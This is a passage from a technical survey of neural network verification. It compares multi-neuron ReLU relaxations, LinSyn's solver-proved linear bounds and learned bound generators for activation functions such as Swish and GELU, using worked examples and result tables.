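Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, avoid merging altogether. Their method, WraLU, uses the fact that the lower side of the hull is already known: it consists of the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z for each neuron. WraLU builds the upper side by starting from an inequality that describes the input region and tilting it upwards until it touches a corner. On the test network, the diamond has corners (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) in terms of (z1, z2), and one of its edges gives the joint inequality:

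1. The edge is 2 + z1 + z2 ≥ 0.
2. Subtract the largest multiple of h1 that keeps the left side non-negative at every corner. Only (2, 0) has h1 above zero. There the left side is 4 and h1 is 2, so the multiple is 2, giving 2 + z1 + z2 − 2·h1 ≥ 0.
3. Do the same for h2. Only (0, 2) has h2 above zero, the left side is again 4, and the multiple is again 2.

The result is 2 + z1 + z2 − 2·h1 − 2·h2 ≥ 0, or h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1. Checking the corners is enough because the left side of the first inequality is a linear function minus positive multiples of ReLUs. ReLU is convex, so the left side is concave and has its minimum over the diamond at a corner.

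WraLU fixes each multiple before moving to the next neuron, so it may miss the best combination and return a region somewhat larger than the hull. Each inequality it starts from normally produces only one upper inequality, which keeps the linear program small. For groups of two to four neurons, Ma and colleagues found that WraLU was up to 30 times faster than PRIMA's method and gave tighter regions with up to 30% fewer inequalities. When they used WraLU within PRIMA, the verifier proved about as many images robust as before, in as little as half the time.

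The approach also extends beyond ReLU. In *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, Ma, Wang and Bai (2025) present WraAct, which first encloses a curved function such as the sigmoid with functions made of two linear pieces, the form ReLU already has. On 100 images, WraAct proved more than 40 robust, compared with fewer than 10 for a one-neuron method. It also proved up to 20 more than PRIMA. According to the paper, WraAct can verify an image on a residual network with 22,000 neurons in less than a minute. *Support Triangle Machine* (2025) instead turns existing one-neuron approximations into multi-neuron ones, which avoids designing the joint version from scratch.

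### Partial multi-neuron relaxation

All these methods add joint inequalities throughout the network. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds them only for groups of two or three neurons chosen for each query.

The verifier bounds the network with DeepPoly and then scores each unstable neuron. It computes linear lower and upper bounds on the output twice, once with the neuron on and once with it off. It then combines the two cases, and the neuron's score is the average width of the resulting output range. Verifiers that split queries into cases use similar scores to choose which neuron to split, since splitting helps most where the relaxation is loose. Shmuel and Katz reason that a joint inequality should help in the same places. Their verifier selects the d highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

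For two neurons, the new inequalities have the form

ε1·(h1 − s1·z1) + ε2·(h2 − s2·z2) ≤ t,

where s1 and s2 are the slopes of the neurons' existing upper or lower lines, and each ε is −1, 0 or 1. With d neurons there are 3ᵈ sign patterns. One has only zeros and 2d involve a single neuron, which leaves 3ᵈ − 2d − 1. That makes 4 patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three. In their worked example they use each pattern twice, once with the slopes of the upper lines and once with those of the lower lines.

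The verifier still has to find t, the bias, which should be as small as soundness allows. It does this by cases. For h1 and h2 on the test network, take ε1 = ε2 = 1 and the chords' slope of ½:

| h1 | h2 | Value of h1 − z1/2 + h2 − z2/2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (z1 + z2)/2 = x1 | 1 |
| on | off | (z1 − z2)/2 = x2 | 1 |
| off | on | (z2 − z1)/2 = −x2 | 1 |
| off | off | −(z1 + z2)/2 = −x1 | 1 |

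The largest value over all cases is 1, so t = 1, and the result is again h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1. Without splitting into cases, the chords give t = 2. In a deeper network, the verifier cannot find the largest values by inspection, so it computes a sound upper bound for each case with a gradient search on a dual problem and uses the largest of these bounds as t. Some cases may be impossible, for example because two neurons are never on together. Including them keeps the inequality valid but can make t larger than necessary.

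Finally, the verifier solves linear programs to tighten the limits on each neuron. In a forward pass, the programs contain the inequalities for the current and earlier layers. In a backward pass, they contain those for the current and later layers, together with the condition that the output violates the property. If a neuron's lower limit then exceeds its upper limit, no violation exists, which completes the proof. Otherwise the verifier repeats the whole process until the limits stop changing, up to ten times.

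In Shmuel and Katz's worked example, DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which narrowly fails to prove that the output is never negative. With eight joint inequalities for one pair of neurons, the range shrinks to between 0.1 and 26.1, which proves it. Grouping neurons in both hidden layers takes twelve inequalities and gives the same range.

### When selecting a few neurons paid off

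Shmuel and Katz tested the method in Marabou, a verifier that splits queries into cases. Marabou normally uses DeepPoly throughout. They replaced it only for the first round of bounds, since repeating the new method for every case would have taken too long. They also tested a version that groups nearly all unstable neurons. The 344 robustness queries concerned MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query:

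| Network | Queries | Solved with selected neurons | Solved with DeepPoly only | Solved with nearly all neurons grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 98 | 33 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 29 | 26 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| All piecewise-linear networks | 272 | 245 | 174 | 40 |
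| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 29 | 10 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| All networks | 344 | 301 | 202 | 94 |

(For DeepPoly on the piecewise-linear networks, the text of the paper gives 156 solved queries, but its table gives 174, which agrees with the sum of the rows.)

Most of the gain over DeepPoly comes from the eight-layer leaky ReLU network, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98. Leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where ReLU is flat. None of the six networks used ReLU alone, so the results are weak evidence of how much a pure ReLU network would gain.

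Grouping nearly all neurons usually used up the time limit before Marabou could finish. The exception was the network with multiplication and softmax, where this full version solved all 36 queries, seven more than the selective version. It took about 108 minutes per query on average, while the selective version took less than a minute for each query it solved.

The extra work slowed down easy queries. On every network except the one with sigmoids, DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough to settle several dozen queries quickly, and unmodified Marabou was faster on those. The new method was faster only on harder queries. It averaged 619 seconds per solved query, compared with 751 for unmodified Marabou, but the two averages cover different sets of queries.

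When Shmuel and Katz kept the forward and backward linear programs but removed the joint inequalities, Marabou solved 194 queries, slightly fewer than with DeepPoly, so the programs alone did not produce the improvement. When they instead chose the layer and neurons at random, it solved 273. Choosing by score helped on only two networks, the one with sign and maximum functions (18 solved instead of 9) and the one with multiplication and softmax (29 instead of 10). On the other four, random neurons worked equally well. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with kPoly and PRIMA to future work.

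### Inequalities found during the search

A verifier can also get joint inequalities from other parts of the verification process. GCP-CROWN (2022) takes them from an integer-programming solver, and BICCOS (2024) derives them from cases the verifier has already ruled out.

An integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU exactly with a variable s that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For h1 on the test network, the upper inequalities are h1 ≤ 2·s1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − s1). If s1 may take any value between 0 and 1, adding half of each inequality gives h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1, the chord. This relaxation is no tighter than the triangle, but inequalities between its on/off variables can link several neurons. Integer-programming solvers generate such inequalities, called cuts, automatically during their search. GCP-CROWN passes them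 to a verifier based on back-substitution, which can use them without solving a full linear program for every bound.

BICCOS needs no separate solver for its cuts. Suppose that a verifier working on Query 2 has examined the case in which h1 and h2 are both on. The output is then 2.5 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.5, so this case contains no violation. Any violation must therefore have at least one of the neurons off, which means that

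s1 + s2 ≤ 1.

This, together with h1 ≤ 2·s1 and h2 ≤ 2·s2, gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the output is again at least 0.5. The remaining cases cannot contain a violation either, and the verifier does not have to examine them separately. Like the pre-activation bounds in Ehlers's verifier, this inequality has to hold only for inputs that could violate the property. For example, it fails at x = (1, 0), where both neurons are on.

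Shmuel and Katz point out that integer programs may take too long to solve for large networks, and that inequalities from earlier cases are not available when the verifier computes its first bounds, before it has split the problem into cases.

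## LinSyn: finding bounds during verification by sampling and proof

All the relaxations described so far use formulas that people derived from the geometry of ReLU. Many networks use other activation functions, each of which needs its own formulas. LinSyn, which Paulsen and Wang released in January 2022, needs only the definition of the function. Whenever a neuron needs linear bounds, the verifier passes l and u to LinSyn, which returns a lower and an upper line that a solver has proved sound on [l, u].

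### Why splitting a function into parts loses tightness

In 2022, the main alternative to LinSyn for an unfamiliar activation function was to break it into simpler operations, bound each one and combine the results. Xu, Shi and Zhang's library, auto_LiRPA, can do this because their 2020 paper, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended CROWN from layered networks to general calculations.

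Paulsen and Wang illustrate the weakness of this approach with Swish, which is x·sigmoid(x). The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Write s for sigmoid(x) and let x range over [−1.5, 5.5]. The lower line comes about as follows:

1. Bound the sigmoid: 0.11x + 0.35 ≤ s ≤ 0.22x + 0.51.
2. Bound the product x·s. Since x ≥ −1.5 and s ≥ 0.18, the product (x + 1.5)·(s − 0.18) is never negative. Multiplying it out gives x·s ≥ 0.18x − 1.5s + 0.27.
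3. Replace s by its upper line, because s has a negative coefficient. The result is x·s ≥ −0.15x − 0.495.

(Paulsen and Wang give only the first and last of these bounds. The formula for the second step appears in Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, and it reproduces their result.)

This line is very loose. At x = 5.5, Swish is 5.48 but the line is −1.32. Most of the error comes from the second step, which treats x and s as independent. Its bound is exact for x = −1.5 with s = 0.996 and for x = 5.5 with s = 0.18, which never occur. For the real combination, x = 5.5 with s = 0.996, it gives −0.23. The third step then replaces s by 1.72, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1.

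Swish never falls below −0.28, so even a horizontal line there would be tighter than decomposition's lower line for every x above −1.43. The best lower line for the function as a whole is about 1.06x − 0.37. Decomposition's upper line, 0.825x + 0.96, is much better and is close to the best possible one. The area between the upper and lower lines is about 24 with decomposition and 6 with the best lines.

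### Sampling and a small linear program

LinSyn uses the minimum-area criterion, like DeepPoly and CROWN, but searches for the line numerically. A sound upper line must lie above the function at infinitely many points. Some solvers can handle this condition and minimise the area in a single step, but Paulsen and Wang found them very slow. LinSyn instead finds a line that is sound at a few sample points, then adjusts it to be sound everywhere.

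The area under a line over [l, u] is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint. This area is linear in the slope c1 and the intercept c2, so the search is a linear program with two variables and one inequality per sample. For a function of several variables, the line becomes a plane, and the volume under it is the volume of the input box times the plane's height at the centre.

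Paulsen and Wang's example is the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The midpoint is 1.25 and the area is 5.625·c1 + 4.5·c2. The best upper line passes through the two samples on either side of the midpoint, which gives a slope of 0.204 and an intercept of 0.511. The paper prints different coefficients, 0.104 and 0.649, but that line is too low at two of the samples:

| Sample | Sigmoid | 0.204x + 0.511 | Printed line, 0.104x + 0.649 |
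|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.307 | 0.545 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.675 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.805 |
| 2.75 | 0.940 | 1.073 | 0.935 |

The line through the samples isn't sound yet, because the sigmoid lies above it between 0.25 and 1.5. The largest violation is about 0.016, near x = 0.91. Raising the line by this amount gives 0.204x + 0.527, which just touches the curve.

Shifting the line keeps the slope fitted to the samples, so the final line is usually slightly worse than the best sound line. Here the best sound line is the tangent at the midpoint, 0.173x + 0.561, and LinSyn's line has less than 1% more area under it. More samples would reduce the difference. For a smooth function like this one, halving the distance between samples cuts the shift to roughly a quarter.

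Ryou and colleagues had already combined sampling, a linear program and a shift in PROVER, their verifier for recurrent networks. They calculated the shift from the points where the derivatives are zero, which required analysing the particular functions they wanted to bound. LinSyn replaces that analysis with a general-purpose optimiser and a proof.

### Estimating the shift and proving the line

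LinSyn estimates the largest violation with L-BFGS-B, a standard local optimiser that follows derivatives from a starting point, which LinSyn chooses by sampling. A local optimiser can miss the largest violation, but Paulsen and Wang argue that activation functions have few local minima where it could get stuck, and they found that the estimate was typically accurate to within 10⁻⁸. LinSyn shifts the line by this estimate plus a small safety margin, then uses dReal to try to prove that the line is a valid bound.

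dReal is an SMT solver. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and such a solver decides whether a logical combination of conditions, here equations and inequalities over real numbers, has a solution. LinSyn asks it for a counterexample: is there an x in [−1, 3.5] at which the sigmoid lies above the line? If there is none, the line is sound.

Exact answers to such questions are not always possible. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, point out that no algorithm can decide every such question once the sine function is allowed. They therefore relax the question by a small number δ, so that the condition f(x) = 0, for instance, becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ. The solver may then give one of two answers:

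- "Unsat" means that the original conditions have no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the relaxed conditions have a solution, although the original ones may not.

Gao and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of functions that includes exponentials and sines, an algorithm can always reach one of these answers if every variable has a bounded range. LinSyn accepts a line only on "unsat", so the relaxation cannot make it accept an unsound line. The relaxation can only make it reject a sound line that passes too close to the curve, which is why LinSyn needs the margin.

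dReal searches by interval arithmetic. On the whole interval [−1, 3.5], the shifted line is at least 0.323 and the sigmoid at most 0.971, which leaves room for a violation. dReal then splits the interval. On [2.375, 3.5], the line is at least 1.012, so this piece contains no counterexample. The pieces around x = 0.91 are much harder, because the line almost touches the curve there. With plain interval arithmetic and LinSyn's margin, they would have to be about five millionths wide.

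Paulsen and Wang set δ to 10⁻⁷ and use a margin of 10⁻⁶ + 2δ. If dReal rejects the line, LinSyn moves it by another 10⁻⁶ and repeats the check until the proof succeeds. A poor estimate from the optimiser therefore slows LinSyn down but doesn't make the bound unsound. If the estimate were off by 0.01, LinSyn would need about 10,000 more calls to dReal.

The activation function can be almost anything, because the sampling and optimisation steps only evaluate it. dReal must support the function's operations, but Paulsen and Wang found no activation function for which this was a problem.

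### LinSyn on ReLU

On ReLU, LinSyn finds the chord if the samples include both end points, because no line that is sound at l and u can pass below the chord between them. The chord needs no correction, so LinSyn adds only the safety margin.

Leaving an end point out of the samples can loosen the bound. On [−2, 2] with samples at −2, −1, 0 and 1, the linear program returns z/3 + 2/3, which is too low by 2/3 at z = 2. Shifting the line up to correct this gives z/3 + 4/3, which has a height of 1.33 at the midpoint, compared with 1 for the chord. Paulsen and Wang's sigmoid example also omits the right end point, but this does no harm because the line is well above the curve there.

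LinSyn maximises the lower line's height at the midpoint. If the samples include 0 and both ends, the result is again DeepPoly's minimum-area rule. In the tied case, u = −l, the linear program has infinitely many optimal solutions, and the lower slope depends on which one the solver returns.

Both unstable neurons of the test network are in this position, with l = −2 and u = 2. The outcome depends on the number of evenly spaced samples:

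- With five samples, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, every slope from 0 to 1 is optimal. Slope 0 would prove Query 3, while slope 1 would prove none of the three queries.
- With four samples, −2, −2/3, 2/3 and 2, the only optimum is z/2 + 1/3. It exceeds ReLU by 1/3 at z = 0, so LinSyn shifts it down to z/2. This slope proves Query 1 but not Query 3.

Although LinSyn works during verification, it uses only l and u, so, like the hand-derived rules, it cannot prove both Query 1 and Query 3 with the same lines. For ReLU, it runs a solver to find lines that a formula gives immediately.

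### Results in 2022

Paulsen and Wang replaced auto_LiRPA's usual bounds with LinSyn's and compared the two versions. For each network, they took 100 random test inputs, left out the misclassified ones and tried to certify the rest. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The log-log function in the table is an S-shaped curve, 1 − e^(−eˣ), and GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that OpenAI used in its early GPT language models.

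| Convolutional network | Certified: auto_LiRPA | Certified: LinSyn | Time: auto_LiRPA | Time: LinSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% | 15 s | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 s | 814 s |
| MNIST, log-log | 0% | 24% | 38 s | 867 s |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% | 69 s | 1,077 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 s | 1,163 s |
| CIFAR-10, log-log | 59% | 69% | 98 s | 717 s |

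LinSyn certified more inputs on all six networks, and its output ranges were often two to five times narrower. The gain was largest for GELU, whose formula in the paper is 0.5x·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³))). This formula contains x three times, and decomposition treats the parts as unrelated each time it multiplies them.

The extra time comes from the number of lines LinSyn has to compute. The MNIST networks have 2,608 neurons that need lines, so 100 images require up to 260,800 pairs. With six threads in parallel, LinSyn produced a pair about every 3 milliseconds. On GELU, where decomposition is also slow, LinSyn took about twice as long as auto_LiRPA on MNIST and slightly less time on CIFAR-10.

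### Recurrent networks and POPQORN

Paulsen and Wang also tested LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. An LSTM updates its state with products such as sigmoid(x)·tanh(y), so the verifier needs planes in two variables to bound them.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, had found such planes by gradient descent, solving a separate optimisation problem for each product during verification. Their method was the first to give guaranteed robustness bounds for LSTMs, but it was slow. On a server with 16 Nvidia K80 GPUs, 1,000 inputs took about 4 hours for LSTMs that read an image in 4 steps and a day for those that read it in 14. For an LSTM with 4 steps and 32 hidden neurons, the method certified changes of up to 0.020 per pixel on average, far below the 0.25 average for the smallest harmful change that an attack found. Ryou and colleagues also criticised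 the method because its gradient search is not guaranteed to find the best plane. The planes from their own linear program approach the optimum as the number of samples grows.

The LSTMs in Paulsen and Wang's experiments classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each word is represented as a list of 64 numbers, and each number of the first word may change by up to 0.04.

| LSTM | Certified: auto_LiRPA | Certified: LinSyn | Time: auto_LiRPA | Time: LinSyn |
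|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 s | 1,074 s |
| Log-log | 16% | 82% | 1,072 s | 2,859 s |
| Hard tanh | not supported | 64% | – | 2,300 s |

On the standard LSTM, decomposition was slightly better and 29 times faster. Paulsen and Wang explain that x and y in sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) are separate variables, so splitting the product loses little. POPQORN also certified 93%, in 1,517 seconds. (For this comparison, Paulsen and Wang give LinSyn's share as 90%. Their introduction describes its accuracy as equal to or better than POPQORN's, which these figures don't quite support.)

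The log-log LSTM also multiplies separate variables, yet decomposition certified only 16%, probably because it has to bound the log-log function as one exponential inside another.

Hard tanh, which limits values to the range from −1 to 1, is the only piecewise-linear function in the experiments and so the closest to ReLU. auto_LiRPA could not handle hard tanh because the tool did not support the maximum of two general expressions. But hard tanh equals ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1, so rewriting the network with ReLUs would have made a comparison possible. Paulsen and Wang did not test a network that uses only ReLU.

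### How the results have aged

In 2026, Kern and colleagues reran LinSyn on the convolutional networks and compared it with a current version of α-CROWN. These are the results for the MNIST networks, where each count is out of 100 images:

| Method | Swish: certified | Swish: time | GELU: certified | GELU: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinSyn | 76 | 1,338 s | 72 | 1,345 s |
| α-CROWN, before optimising slopes | 34 | 10 s | 64 | 7 s |
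| α-CROWN, after optimising slopes | 47 | 3,959 s | 70 | 3,488 s |

LinSyn's counts match those from 2022, but its times are less reliable because Kern and colleagues had to replace a software library to run it. α-CROWN now has a custom relaxation for GELU, which raised the count from 1 to 64 before any optimisation. Most of LinSyn's advantage on GELU was therefore due to the lack of a good formula at the time. On Swish, LinSyn is still well ahead, even after α-CROWN optimises its slopes for the query.

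Verifiers for LSTMs have improved by adapting the planes to the query. Ryou and colleagues compute several sound planes for each product and use gradient descent to adjust their weighted average, which is sound for any choice of weights. Shi and colleagues do something similar with two planes that enclose equal volumes, so neither is better by the minimum-volume criterion. On an LSTM for MNIST, their verifier proved 82 of 100 images robust without splitting queries into cases, compared with 63 for PROVER. They did not compare it with LinSyn.

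LinSyn's lines are hard to optimise in this way because dReal would have to prove every new line. Kern and colleagues use 40 gradient steps for each network. At 1,338 seconds per step, LinSyn would need about 15 hours for the Swish network. Paulsen and Wang's next method does most of the work before verification, by learning a generator function from examples.

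## Learning a bound generator ahead of time from examples

LinSyn runs a search and a proof for every neuron in every query. Later the same year, *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) moved both steps ahead of verification. Their second method builds a generator function once for each activation function. Machine learning produces lines that are nearly right, and a solver then computes a correction that makes them sound for every interval the generator covers. The verifier then only has to look up a formula and evaluate it.

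### Two templates

The space of possible generator functions is infinite, so Paulsen and Wang restrict the search to two templates, which they took from hand-derived rules. For an activation function σ, the upper line has one of these forms:

- Two-point: the line through the end points (l, σ(l)) and (u, σ(u)), raised by ε.
- Tangent: σ′(t)·(z − t) + σ(t) + ε, the line that touches σ at the point t, raised by ε.

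Here σ′ is the derivative of σ, and ε is a constant correction that ensures soundness. For the two-point template, only ε has to be found. The tangent template also requires a function g(l, u) that returns t. To get lower lines for σ, the method finds upper lines for −σ and negates them.

People still use the same two forms when they derive bounds by hand. For GELU on an interval containing 0, Shi and colleagues use the line through the end points as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound.

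### Dividing the intervals into boxes

No single template suits every interval. Paulsen and Wang treat each interval [l, u] as the point (l, u) in a plane and divide the region from −10 to 10 on both axes into 6,400 square boxes, each 0.25 wide. Of these, 3,240 contain valid intervals, where l is less than u. Each box gets its own template and correction.

To choose the template, the method samples intervals from the box and tests the two-point line on each of them at sampled values of z. If it finds no violation for more than half of the intervals, it uses the two-point template for the box. Otherwise it uses the tangent template. A poor choice makes the bound looser, but the bound is still sound because the method corrects it later.

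### Learning the tangent point

For each box with a tangent template, the method learns g from examples:

1. Sample an interval [l, u] from the box.
2. Find a nearly optimal line with a linear program over sample points, as LinSyn does, but skip the proof.
3. Search for a point t where σ has the same slope as this line. Keep the example if the tangent at t also has nearly the same intercept, to within 0.01, and discard it otherwise.
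4. Fit two models to the examples, a linear regression c1·l + c2·u + c3 and a small ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons. Keep the one with the smaller average error.

The models could have predicted the slope and intercept directly, but t is usually a much simpler function of l and u. Suppose that σ curves upwards on the whole interval. The lower line with the least area is then the tangent at the midpoint, because no sound lower line can be above σ there. So t = (l + u)/2, which a linear regression can represent exactly. Swish, for example, curves upwards between about −2.4 and 2.4:

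| Interval | Tangent point t | Slope of the lower line | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2.2, −1.8] | −2 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| [−1.2, −0.8] | −1 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| [−0.2, 0.2] | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| [0.8, 1.2] | 1 | 0.93 | −0.20 |
| [1.8, 2.2] | 2 | 1.09 | −0.42 |

The tangent point rises in equal steps, while the slope rises unevenly and the intercept rises and then falls. Paulsen and Wang plotted their training examples and found a similar pattern. The tangent point was close to linear in most regions, but the slope was highly nonlinear near the centre.

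Errors in t also do less harm than errors in the intercept. Before the correction, the tangent touches σ even if the model predicts the wrong point. On [−0.2, 0.2], an error of 0.1 in t lowers the line at the midpoint by 0.0025, and the line is still sound. An error of 0.1 in the intercept would move the whole line by 0.1, and a shift in the wrong direction would make the line unsound.

### One correction for a whole box

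LinSyn has to prove one line sound on one interval, so its proof involves a single variable, z. The learned generator must be sound for every interval in a box, so its proof also involves the interval's endpoints, l and u. This proof must bound the largest amount by which σ(z) exceeds the upper line, over all l < u in the box and all z between l and u.

Paulsen and Wang use IbexOpt, a global optimiser based on interval arithmetic. It splits the space of possible values into pieces, bounds the violation on each piece, and discards combinations that break the conditions, such as those with z outside [l, u]. This gives a proven upper limit on the violation, and setting ε to that limit makes the template sound, however badly the model predicts t.

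The interval with the worst violation therefore determines the correction for all its neighbours. Kern and colleagues show the effect for Mish, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), in a box with l between −9 and −8 and u between −1 and 0. To see how the loss arises, suppose that g returned t = −5 for the whole box:

- On [−9, −1], −5 is the midpoint and the tangent there is the best upper line. It needs no correction.
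- On [−9, 0], the same line has the value −0.167 at z = 0, where Mish is 0, so it must rise by at least 0.167.

Because one ε applies to the whole box, the line for [−9, −1] must also rise by 0.167, which adds about 1.3 to the area under it. Smaller boxes limit this added area. This box is 1 wide, but with the width of 0.25 used in the 2022 experiments, only intervals with u above −0.25 would share that correction.

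Very narrow intervals cause a different problem, because the slope in the two-point template has u − l in the denominator and interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator separately. As u − l approaches 0, the computed range of slopes becomes infinite, even though the actual slope stays moderate. The proof therefore covers only intervals at least 0.01 wide. A verifier could handle a narrower interval soundly by first widening it to 0.01.

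### Lookup during verification

The boxes lie on a regular grid, so the verifier finds the right one by rounding l down and u up to multiples of 0.25. For [−1.1, 2.3] this gives −1.25 and 2.5, which together are the dictionary key for the template. The lookup time doesn't depend on the number of boxes. The verifier then evaluates either the two-point formula or both g and the tangent formula, without running a solver or needing further proof.

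### Results against decomposition

Paulsen and Wang built generators for five activation functions and plugged them into auto_LiRPA in place of its usual bounds, which come from decomposition. Besides Swish, GELU and Mish, they used LiSHT, which is x·tanh(x), and AtanSq, which is arctan(x)² − x. The robustness queries had the same set-up as in the LinSyn experiments. auto_LiRPA had no bounds for arctan, which leaves eight networks for the comparison:

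| Convolutional network | Certified: auto_LiRPA | Certified: learned generator | Size of output set, learned ÷ auto_LiRPA | Time: auto_LiRPA | Time: learned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 74% | 0.59 | 15 s | 195 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 70% | 0.22 | 359 s | 289 s |
| MNIST, Mish | 0% | 28% | 0.29 | 50 s | 236 s |
| MNIST, LiSHT | 0% | 11% | 0.32 | 15 s | 289 s |
| MNIST, AtanSq | – | 16% | – | – | 233 s |
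| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% | 0.42 | 69 s | 300 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 29% | 0.21 | 1,217 s | 419 s |
| CIFAR-10, Mish | 0% | 29% | 0.17 | 202 s | 363 s |
| CIFAR-10, LiSHT | 0% | 0% | 0.09 | 68 s | 303 s |
| CIFAR-10, AtanSq | – | 22% | – | – | 347 s |

The learned generator certified more images on seven of the eight networks. On the eighth, a CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT activations, neither method certified any images, although the learned bounds were much tighter.

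Paulsen and Wang describe the output sets as 2 to 10 times smaller, and define size as the volume of the box that encloses all ten outputs. If the ratios compare volumes, a ratio of 0.22 would mean that each output range was only about 14% narrower, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 1% to 70% in certified images. The ratios are more likely to compare widths, since LinSyn's ranges on similar networks were often two to five times narrower than auto_LiRPA's.

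Paulsen and Wang caution against directly comparing the running times of the two approaches, because auto_LiRPA is highly optimised for parallel computation and their own code is not. However, decomposition takes longer for functions with more parts, such as GELU, while the learned generator needs one lookup per neuron for any function.

LinSyn is a more informative comparison, as it also bounds each function as a whole. On the four networks with Swish or GELU, the learned generator certified at most 2 percentage points fewer images than LinSyn had, and took between a quarter and just over a third of the time. The difference in speed was larger when Kern and colleagues ran both methods on the same cluster. The MNIST network with Swish took 115 seconds with the learned generator and 1,338 with LinSyn.

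### The cost of preparation

These are the processor times for building each generator:

| Activation function | Choosing templates | Learning | Proving soundness | Total | Boxes with the two-point template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 81 s | 1,762 s | 20,815 s | 6.3 h | 45% |
| GELU | 104 s | 2,113 s | 45,504 s | 13.3 h | 57% |
| Mish | 96 s | 2,052 s | 38,156 s | 11.2 h | 45% |
| LiSHT | 83 s | 1,650 s | 61,910 s | 17.7 h | 46% |
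| AtanSq | 85 s | 1,701 s | 18,251 s | 5.6 h | 38% |

All three steps can run in parallel, so on the eight-core machine used in the experiments the wait was about an eighth of the total time, or between 0.7 and 2.2 hours. The Swish generator saves about 600 seconds per 100 MNIST images compared with LinSyn, which makes up for the wait after roughly 500 images. The GELU generator needs about 1,100 images. These are rough estimates because the times come from separate experiments. One generator works for every network that uses the same activation function.

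The soundness proof accounts for more than 90% of the preparation time in every row, so a table that needs no proof is much faster to build. Shi and colleagues also enumerate pairs of l and u in advance, but they store the point at which a verifier should split the interval into two cases. Any split point is sound, so a slightly wrong entry only makes the bounds looser. Their table took between 49 and 761 seconds per model to build.

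### Where the learned bounds are loose

The generator has no templates outside the range from −10 to 10, so in the 2022 experiments the verifier fell back there to interval bounds computed by dReal, the solver that LinSyn uses for its proofs. The bounds loosen abruptly when an interval extends past this range. Swish is almost a straight line on [9, 10], so good linear bounds enclose almost no area. On [9, 10.1], the fallback gives constant bounds of about 9 and 10.1, which enclose an area of about 1.2. A wider range would avoid this but would need more boxes and more proofs, and doubling the range would quadruple the number of boxes.

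Kern and colleagues reran the method in 2026 on the MNIST networks. Their own method, SLiR, also starts from lines that minimise the area. The SLiR column shows its results before it adjusts any slopes to the query. The upper limit in the last column again comes from an attack.

| Activation function | Learned generator | α-CROWN, before optimising | α-CROWN, after optimising | SLiR, before optimising | Upper limit |
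|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 74 | 34 | 47 | 76 | 86 |
| GELU | 70 | 64 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Mish | 28 | 0 | 6 | 63 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 11 | 0 | 9 | 81 | 95 |
| AtanSq | 16 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 88 |

The learned generator matched or beat α-CROWN on all five networks, even after α-CROWN had spent about an hour or more optimising each one. On Swish, GELU and AtanSq, it also came within 2 images of SLiR's starting lines. On Mish and LiSHT it fell far behind them, which shows that much better fixed lines exist for these functions than the generator returns. Kern and colleagues give examples of three causes: a correction that is too large for most of the box, a badly predicted tangent point, and the fallback outside the fixed range. They do not measure how much each contributes.

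Even a perfect generator of this kind would choose t without knowing the query. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for tangent points during verification. For a sigmoid or tanh network, an automatic tuning program tries different values for two numbers that all neurons share, a starting point and a multiplier. Each neuron's tangent point begins at the starting point and moves outwards by the multiplier until the tangent is sound. The program keeps the pair that gives the best output bound for the query. The search improved the lower bound on the output by 25% on average over the previous best method, but it starts again for each query.

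### The templates on ReLU

Paulsen and Wang define their method for differentiable functions. They argue that this covers any practical activation function, because training by gradient descent normally requires a derivative. ReLU networks are trained this way even though ReLU has no derivative at 0. The templates still work for ReLU if the tangent point is never exactly 0.

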